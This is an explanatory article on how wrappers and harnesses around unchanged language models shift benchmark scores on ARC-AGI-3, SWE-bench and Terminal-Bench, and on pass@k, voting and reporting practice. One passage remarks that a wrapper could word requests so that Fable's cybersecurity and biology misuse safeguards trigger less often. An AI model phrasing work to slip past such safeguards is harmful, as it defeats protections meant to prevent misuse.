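# Raising a model's benchmark score with a wrapper: how the gains are made, measured and reported

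## What a wrapper is, and why one model has several scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that train language models publish benchmark scores with each release, and customers, journalists and safety researchers use those scores to compare models. A language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text. Other software has to give it the task, carry out the actions it requests and pass its answer to the grader. A *wrapper* is any software around an unchanged model that affects its answers. The model inside is the *base model*, and its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. When a model works through many steps, running tools and responding to the results, engineers call its wrapper a *harness* or a *scaffold*, and they call the model and harness together an *agent*.

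Some wrappers are a few lines of code that send a question and store the reply. Others are products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model edits files and runs programs. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind that puzzle-game benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% with one wrapper and 99.9% with another. The difference is usually smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, the research institute Epoch AI found that switching the wrapper changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

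Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Code, the harness from the model's maker, scored lowest at 58.0%, and a harness named ForgeCode scored highest at 79.8%. Published scores for one model can therefore differ by about 22 points. Different teams built the harnesses, presumably with different amounts of effort, and could study the public tasks first, so this is not a controlled experiment and the gap doesn't measure the effect of any particular design feature.

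### One task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified includes a bug report about Django, a framework for building websites, whose login code queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The human fix, which OpenAI reprinted in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), adds a condition that makes the function return early. A benchmark run starts from the bug report and the code before that fix.

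The harness first builds a prompt. The one in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the model the bug report, the repository, the available tools and the number of tokens (word fragments) it may use, and tells it not to change the tests. Without that last instruction, a model might rename a method, and the official tests, which still use the old name, would then fail a correct repair. A single instruction can therefore change the score without changing the model's skill at fixing bugs. The wrapper's author also picks the sampling settings, which control how random each reply is.

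The model then replies with text, which the harness classifies as a final answer, a request to use a tool, or a malformed reply. The rules for this can be loose or strict. The harness that ARC Prize publishes for ARC-AGI-3 accepts either free text that contains the name of an available action or structured data with exactly one action, and a click needs two whole-number coordinates between 0 and 63. If the reply breaks the rules, the harness may prompt the model again, return an error message or count the turn as lost. A model that makes formatting mistakes gets a different score under each policy.

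Suppose the model's reply contains a request to search the Django code for the login function. The harness runs the search, and its developer has already decided which tools exist, how the prompt describes them, and whether a ten-thousand-line result is returned whole or cut short. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, credits an early harness, SWE-agent, with the first empirical demonstration that this interface matters, because redesigning it substantially raised SWE-bench scores with the same base model.

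Next, the result goes back to the model. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must resend whatever it should know. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write this down as a loop. Let s_t be the agent's full state at step t, including any stored memory. The harness turns it into a context c(s_t), and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution over actions given that context:

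a_t ~ π(· | c(s_t))

The action produces an observation o_t, such as the search result, and the harness combines s_t, a_t and o_t into the next state. Training fixes π, while the wrapper's author writes c and the rule for updating the state. If the agent meets a failing test at step 5, that failure can influence step 30 only if c still includes it. The loop can repeat many times, and *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) mentions tens or hundreds of tool calls per task. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces an earlier part of the session with a summary.

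When the model signals that it has finished, the harness may end the run or send the model back to check its work. Limits on steps, tokens or time can also end the run, and the benchmark sets some of these limits. For example, Terminal-Bench has allowed every agent eight hours per task since late August 2026.

Finally, a grader scores the answer. For the Django bug, it runs two groups of tests that the model never saw. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while the second passed before the repair and should still pass. Both groups must pass. The grader is part of the benchmark, and the wrapper only determines which answer reaches it. Anthropic's engineers call each attempt a *trial* and its complete record a *transcript*.

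The tasks and the machines they run on affect scores too. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Some had depended on outside software that later changed, some allowed too few computing resources, and some had tests that contradicted the instructions (one asked for a query in PostgreSQL and tested for Spark SQL). After the repairs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, the largest gain among the harness-model pairs the team compared. The same pair is at the bottom of the list from Gorinova and colleagues, where its harness may have looked weaker than it is because the faulty tasks happened to hurt this pair most.

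### Three ways to change a wrapper

Later gains come from three kinds of change to the run above. One is to ask the model more than once. The wrapper collects several candidate answers, or has the model revise its own, and then keeps one. It may pick the most common answer or use a *verifier*, which is a test, program or model that judges candidates without access to the official solution.

Another is to improve what surrounds each call, such as the tools, the memory and the selection of what goes into the context. In the Django case, this could be a search tool that returns the relevant function instead of a whole file.

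In the remaining approach, a program, often one that uses a language model, edits the harness, runs it on tasks and keeps the edits that help. Zhang and colleagues cite one such system, AHE, which raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The edits such programs keep are usually of the other two kinds, so the categories describe how people arrive at a wrapper as much as what it contains.

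### The terms behind a score

A *headline score* is the result that a lab or a benchmark's organisers publish for a model and that others compare against, such as the ARC-AGI-3 figure in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A *baseline* is the same model's score without the wrapper, or with a plain reference wrapper. The size of a reported gain depends on which baseline is used. ForgeCode's 79.8% is 21.8 points above Claude Code's score, but only 16.9 points above the 62.9% that the same model scored with Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's reference agent.

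*Pass@1* is the share of tasks solved when the grader marks one final answer per task. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k answers is correct. If a wrapper drafts ten answers and submits one, its score is still pass@1, even though it has done perhaps ten times the work of a single attempt.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Gorinova and colleagues point out that it can change the quality of the output even when the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. In *Agentic Coding*, Snorkel AI, which contributes to Terminal-Bench, treats effort as a setting of the harness rather than the benchmark. Two leaderboard rows labelled "Opus" may therefore come from runs with quite different amounts of thinking.

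Scores also depend on which tasks the tester used. Anyone can download a *public* set. Organisers withhold a *semi-private* set from the public, but they must send its tasks to model providers' servers whenever they test a commercial model. ARC Prize requires providers to agree to retain none of this data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. Organisers share a *fully private* set with almost nobody. The sets can also differ in difficulty. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 called its public games easier in their April 2026 paper, but in their current testing policy they call them harder and expect semi-private scores to be higher. Comparing a public score with a semi-private one is therefore a poor way to measure a gain on that benchmark.

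### The benchmarks that recur

- ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker gets a few examples of a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid, which takes people about 300 seconds on average. ARC Prize tests models on it with no agent harness and no tools. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the size of the semi-private set as 120 tasks.
- ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still puzzles with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions or a stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1% for that level.
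- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, which experts selected from a larger collection.
- SWE-Bench Pro follows the same plan with longer jobs. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. The public part has 731.
- Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written instruction and a container, an isolated software environment in which to carry it out. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains, each task also comes with a test suite and a reference solution. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks and version 4.0 has 66.
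- GAIA asks questions of the kind one might give an assistant with a browser and a folder of files. Finding the answer takes several steps, but the answer itself is short and easy to check.
- LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests. A solution counts if it passes the contest's tests.

### Why the border between model and wrapper moves

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper recounts that it began as an outside technique that researchers wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally, under the names Q* and Strawberry, and sold the result as o1, a model that reasons at length without special prompting. The same kind of improvement that an experimenter would have recorded as a wrapper gain in 2022 was therefore part of the base model's score after o1. ARC Prize expects the most general harness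 ideas to continue being built into models, and Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights.

A gain measured on last year's model may shrink on a newer one, because some harness parts exist only to make up for one model's weakness. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suffered from "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work early as its context fills. Compaction did not fix this, so they made the harness start fresh sessions from a written handover, which used more tokens and added delay. On a model without this tendency, the restarts might add tokens and delay with no benefit. Better models do not necessarily make harnesses obsolete, however. Zhang and colleagues observe that the makers of Claude Code redesigned its components as models improved rather than simply removing them.

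Wrappers also influence models. Gorinova and colleagues note that developers may tune a model on particular tool formats. The model can then fit one harness well and another badly, even before it starts reasoning about the task.

Outsiders can't see where a commercial model ends and its wrapper begins, because they send requests to the provider's servers, where the provider may run tools of its own. In practice, "without a wrapper" therefore means without any *further* wrapper. ARC Prize said in its April paper that official ARC-AGI-3 results would use no harness, but the test still supplied a system prompt. That prompt included a small memory policy: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." By September, ARC Prize had dropped the idea of a harness-free score and was reporting results under two named harnesses.

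### Three readings of one score

Zhang and colleagues describe how people use the same score to conclude that a model is good, that the field is advancing, or that a particular agent is fit for use. Their position paper argues that only the conclusion about an agent is well defined, because an agent is what the benchmark tested. They limit the argument to long tasks and models of similar strength. Within those limits it seems right, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

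A tester who wants to show that one model is better than another has to run both in the same harness, or run every model in every harness and separate the two effects statistically. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code. Comparing that 55.4% with a rival's score in its own preferred harness would be weak evidence of which model was stronger. Even a ranking made in a single harness holds only for that harness, because another may suit some models better than others.

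A claim about the field's progress needs a test that measures the same thing from year to year. Top scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Models surely improved over this period, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of each rise came from better models, how much from harnesses and how much from leaked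 solutions.

Scores are easiest to interpret for someone choosing an agent, because they describe the whole system that person would use. They still need to know whether the benchmark resembles their work. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 code changes that agents proposed in real repositories. Maintainers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified are above 70%. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks were different, and maintainers can reject working code for reasons that no test covers.

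## Finding out what the lab's headline score measured

A wrapper's gain is the difference between two scores, and the wrapper's builder often produces only one of them. Suppose someone builds a wrapper in which GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September 2026, scores 98% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has published twelve scores for that model on the semi-private games, from 17.5% to 99.9%. The wrapper's score is about 80 points above the lowest of these, about 35 points above the best score in ARC Prize's plain harness (62.7%), and about two points below the highest. The builder therefore has to know which conditions produced a headline score before using it as a baseline.

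### What to look for in the footnotes

Labs usually put these conditions in footnotes, appendices or the *system card*, a long document about testing and safety that accompanies a new model. The details to recover are:

- the exact model version, since labs sometimes test a build that differs from the one they sell
- the reasoning effort, and whether customers can select it
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is pass@1 or pass@k
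- any vote or other rule that picked one answer from several
- the tools, including web search or code execution on the provider's servers
- the harness, its version and its system prompt
- the context handling, meaning what the harness resends, summarises or drops between calls
- the set or subset of tasks
- the number of complete runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them
- the treatment of refusals, timeouts and other unfinished tasks

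Unfinished tasks are easy to overlook. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts them as incorrect. But when timeouts stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from finishing ARC-AGI-2 at its highest effort, ARC Prize left out the whole score, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both policies are defensible, but they give very different baselines.

People argued about such details before today's agents existed. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini's score came from sampling 32 answers per question and using the most common one when enough of them agreed. GPT-4 had answered once, after seeing five worked examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% under GPT-4's conditions, which put it behind, but it led by almost three points when both models had 32 samples. Google's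 technical report included all of these figures, but the headline comparison used a different method for each model.

In February 2025, xAI's charts showed a score for Grok 3 on a mathematics contest based on a vote among 64 answers to each problem. They left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored higher than Grok 3 when each model gave a single answer.

OpenAI's o3 had a larger discrepancy. The company said in December 2024 that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model the following April. Epoch said OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, more computation or a different selection of problems. The released o3 also differed from the version announced in December, so at least four items on the list above may have changed at once.

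The organisers of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles, stated the conditions alongside o3's scores. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, announced that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training set.

### A baseline that was meant to have no harness

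The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to avoid the problem by removing the harness. Their April paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that hand-built harnesses did well on some games and failed on others, and argued that a future general intelligence should not need task-specific help with an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. At release, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

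The same prompt affected models differently. By June, ARC Prize had noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with a bare action such as "ACTION1", while other models wrote out their thoughts first. Since the test carried only visible replies forward to the next turn, a model that replied with bare actions had no notes from earlier turns. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to state that the context would carry forward. Retesting the six models already on the leaderboard would have cost about $40,000, so it kept their old scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. That score and Opus 4.8's 1.5% therefore come from different prompts as well as different models.

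In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then took the lead with 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus 5 was run only at High effort because the testing window was short, while Sol's score came from its max setting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives the cost of the runs as $20,700 for Opus 5 and $25,100 for Sol. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning.

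Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI, the company behind Sol, published its own explanation of the gap in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had started from ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5's failures and saw much the same thing in Sol's attempts. The model dwelt on each action and made little progress. But they traced much of the confusion to what the harness was throwing away. In a transcript, a model that has lost its notes can look very similar to one that can't work out a rule.

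### Why discarding the reasoning hurts

A reasoning model writes private reasoning before its reply. ARC Prize's harness kept the reply and dropped the reasoning after every action. In the previous section's notation, the context c(s_t) held past moves, grids and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind the moves.

Suppose that on turn 20 a model works out that a coloured bar moves only while a switch is on, plans six moves around that rule, and replies with the first. On turn 21 it can still see the first move, but the rule and the other five moves are gone unless it wrote them in its reply. It has to infer the rule again from the grids, which uses tokens every turn, and it might infer a different rule or start on another plan. OpenAI found that Sol thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained.

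The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for at most 42 grids. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions on the first level of one game. A player that needed that many would have lost its earliest experiments before finishing the level.

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in context, and its own products keep it there. Removing that reasoning also tests the model in a situation it has been trained on less.

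OpenAI turned on two settings of its *API*, the interface through which developers' programs call a model. One kept the model's reasoning between turns, and the other replaced the cut-off with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published only one score for both settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

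### Was 38.3% better than 30.2%?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's official 7.8% come from the 55 semi-private ones. The proper baseline for 38.3% is 13.3%, so the gain is 25 points, not the roughly 30 points obtained by subtracting 7.8%.

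The public games also seem to have been easier for models during these months. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private set. For Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reported 4.9% and about 1.5%. The comparison therefore probably favors Sol. But it doesn't show that Opus 5 played better either, because the two official runs differed in effort and possibly in what each provider's interface preserved. According to The Decoder, it is an open question whether ARC Prize called OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the official scores didn't compare the models under equal conditions.

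In his response, Chollet ruled out any harness built specially for the benchmark or hard-coded with information about its format. He accepted general API settings that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

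The distinction is useful beyond this benchmark. Anyone can read a provider's documentation to see whether a setting is on general sale, but outsiders mostly have to trust the provider about whether somebody developed or tuned it with a particular benchmark in mind.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize ran it under both conditions. The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface that works the same way for every provider, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* uses the provider's own context features. For Astra, that meant preserving its hidden reasoning state between requests and compacting long conversations. The results on the semi-private set were:

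| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
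| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two scores people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, compare max effort with high effort. At the same effort level, the adapter raises the score by 36 to 80 points. It also costs less in every row. Across public and semi-private games, when both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

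Runs at higher effort cost less under the adapter, and in the Standard harness the run at max effort was the cheapest. A game lasts many turns, and a model that works out the rules early probably needs fewer of them, which can save more than the extra thinking costs.

The bottom row complicates the explanation from July. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that rise would then have to come from how the adapter keeps and compacts the visible conversation. No run in the table used only one of the two features, so the results don't confirm this or rule it out.

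Another strange result is that "none" beat "low" by 18 points in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort reasons privately and loses the result. The June problem with bare actions fits this guess. But each figure comes from a single run, so part of the gap could be chance.

### The case for each harness, and the policy now

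ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison across providers. The harness gives the model all the information a player needs and leaves it to decide what is worth writing down, which is itself a skill. The organisers think a future general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. Allowing every provider's features would also make the rankings depend on engineering that outsiders can't inspect, since even ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning state.

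The argument for the Provider Adapter is that it is closer to what customers use. OpenAI recommends its two settings to developers and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them underestimates what those products can do. Testing every model through the same interface can also put some at a disadvantage. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that usually reasons in its visible replies, and the score doesn't distinguish that loss from lower intelligence.

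ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, and each is useful for a different comparison. For a new wrapper, the Provider Adapter score at the same effort is the better baseline. Any customer can reach that score by changing two settings, so a builder who measures gains from the Standard score takes credit for the provider's work. The Standard score is the right baseline for measuring how much memory handling of any kind contributes.

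ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires each condition to be clearly labeled, uses one run without averaging, and disables extra tools unless the configuration declares them. It specifically bans web search because queries could leak semi-private tasks. It also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded.

ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one figure per model without labelling the harness, listing 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column. The GPT-6 figure matches the Provider Adapter run, while the GPT-5.6 figure comes from the older official test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had published this comparison without the caveat. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like pair, which is still a rise of 55 points.

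By November, the same page listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores leave almost no room for a wrapper to improve, so a builder who reports a large gain on one of these models must be using a different baseline and should name it.

### How labs describe their coding scores

Coding benchmarks have no single organiser running every model, so the labs' own notes matter more. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) summarises the notes in Anthropic's system card. Unless marked otherwise, each score is an average of five trials at max effort with default sampling. Anthropic copied its competitors' figures from their own publications and did not rerun them. The description is open and fairly complete, but a row of the table mixes Anthropic's test conditions with those of its rivals, so subtracting one column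 from another doesn't isolate the difference between the models.

A lab's headline score may come from a harness other than its own. Agentpedia reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, rather than Anthropic's Claude Code. A team that improves on Claude Code would therefore need a new Claude Code run as its baseline.

Fable's scores also reflect a wrapper that ordinary customers can't remove. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, the safeguards triggered a fallback to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 alone 82.7%. Digital Applied attributes the small gaps between Fable and Mythos to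 the fallback, not to ability. A wrapper could therefore raise Fable's score by phrasing requests so that they trigger the safeguards less often, which would leave more of the work to Fable.

Outside testers have had to decide how to count trials in which a fallback model was used. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback models allowed, and 79.03% when tasks they helped with count as failures. Fallback models were used on 23 of 267 tasks, and the two percentages imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded. A tester who used the stricter count for the baseline and the looser one for the wrapper could therefore report a six-point gain even if the wrapper had no effect.

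Testers can miss the substitution. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event. Artificial Analysis addresses this in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by including the condition in the entry's name, "Max, Default Fallback".

Different setups sometimes produce similar scores. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of scientific investigations carried out in a command line. Vellum compares Anthropic's 29.0% for Opus 5 on it with the 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which used Claude Code and three trials per task. The standard error for each model is 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the one-point difference is well within the noise, and either figure would have served as a baseline.

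Published numbers can also change. According to TNW, Fortune magazine compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 launch post and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure reflected a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. The lower figure is ARC Prize's result at max effort in the Provider Adapter.

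Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a milder explanation, which is that checkpoints, harnesses and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score. Until they do, it's sensible to save a dated copy of any page that supplies a baseline.

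### When a detail is missing

If the footnotes leave out something that could plausibly affect the score, the tester should rerun the baseline, using the plain harness and the new wrapper on the same model version, at the same effort, on the same tasks and with the same rule for failures. If the rerun baseline is close to the published score, the tester has probably reproduced the lab's conditions. Otherwise, some undisclosed condition differs, and the wrapper's gain should be measured only against the tester's own baseline.

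On ARC-AGI-3's public games, a tester can fairly easily find out what a lab's headline score measured. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes an open harness that takes a model configuration and a list of games, stores the full replies locally and saves a scorecard online. It retries invalid structured replies, and a competing wrapper should do the same. ARC Prize also publishes replays, which let a tester compare individual games as well as totals.

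Outsiders can't rerun the semi-private test, but they can measure both conditions on the public set, as OpenAI did with Sol, provided they report the result as a public-set gain and don't add it to the official score. If money is short, they can run both conditions on fewer games, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

A fair rerun may need the lab's help. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". A tester without such a guide might configure the baseline badly and then credit the new wrapper with a gain that comes from correcting the mistake. A builder making a public claim should at least follow the provider's documented recommendations in the baseline run as well.

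Sometimes a rerun is impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model or the run costs too much. The builder can still publish the wrapper's score with its conditions, next to the old headline score and a list of what is unknown about that score. The difference between the two scores has several possible causes, so the builder shouldn't report it as the wrapper's gain. For example, Nvidia's harness for Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, but the official 30.2% came from a single run at one effort level, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

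## Drawing many answers, choosing among them and revising them

The simplest wrapper sends the model the same question several times. Sampling makes replies differ from run to run, so a model that fails a task once may solve it on another attempt. If it succeeds on 30% of attempts, ten attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. But the wrapper has to submit one of the ten, and it can easily pick a wrong one.

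### Pass@k for one task and for a benchmark

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.3 and k = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so pass@10 is about 97%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its tasks.

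A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from n sampled answers, of which c were correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. For a task with p = 0.5 and two samples, the true pass@2 is 75%, but this estimate averages 62.5%. The standard formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

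C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If 3 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible choices and 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 91.7%. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every choice includes a correct answer and the estimate is 100%.

The formulas apply to each task separately. Using a benchmark's average success rate instead gives too high a result. For example, if half the tasks have p = 0.55 and the other half p = 0.05, the average is 0.30, and putting that into the formula gives a pass@10 of 97%. Ten attempts would actually solve nearly all of the first half but only 40% of the second, so the correct figure is 70%.

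Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k in this way. They describe the spread as a correlation between attempts at the same task, which would be 0 if all tasks were equally hard and 1 if the model solved each task either always or never. They measured values between 0.41 and 0.61 on two sets of mathematics problems. They also compared five separate sessions with the same model and found that attempts at a single problem have almost no influence on one another. The independence assumption is therefore reasonable for a single task, and the shortfall comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

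That mix also explains why returns diminish slowly over many samples. The first few samples solve the easy tasks, and later ones gradually solve tasks where success is rare. Under a common model of how difficulty varies, the share of tasks still unsolved after n samples is proportional to n^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard tasks. With α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

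### What thousands of attempts can find

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. They called the share of problems with at least one correct answer *coverage*, which is the same as pass@k. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, but models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

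The best-known result from this work is on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports in the style of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. The 56% is pass@250, which counts a bug as solved if any of the 250 repairs passed the benchmark's own tests. A wrapper competing on the benchmark has to choose one repair without those tests, so 56% is an upper limit on its score with these samples.

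Brown and colleagues measured how well a wrapper could pick out correct answers to mathematics problems, where no test suite was available. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage on a problem set called MATH from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used majority voting or reward models (models trained to score answers) to choose the answer, the same increase in samples raised the score by at most 0.9 points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

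*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. A new base model can change both quantities, and not always in the same direction. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Such a model gives better first answers but a poorer pool to choose from, so a sampling wrapper may gain less on it than on its predecessor. The paper recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k, from 1 to 256, because a single value can hide this trade-off.

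### Voting settles on the most common answer

Majority voting submits the answer that appears most often, even if it appears less than half the time. It needs no judge, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

Whether voting works depends as much on how the wrong answers are distributed as on how often the model is right. In the earlier task with p = 0.3, if the other 70% of attempts scatter over dozens of different mistakes, the right answer is easily the largest group and wins the vote. If 45% of attempts make the same mistake, that mistake wins. A single attempt is then still right 30% of the time, but a vote among a thousand attempts is almost never right.

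With more samples, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most common answer, and the benchmark score converges on the share of tasks where that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this ceiling from records of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely improved afterwards, while coverage rose to 88%. On easier school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage after 10,000 attempts, but voting levelled off at 87%.

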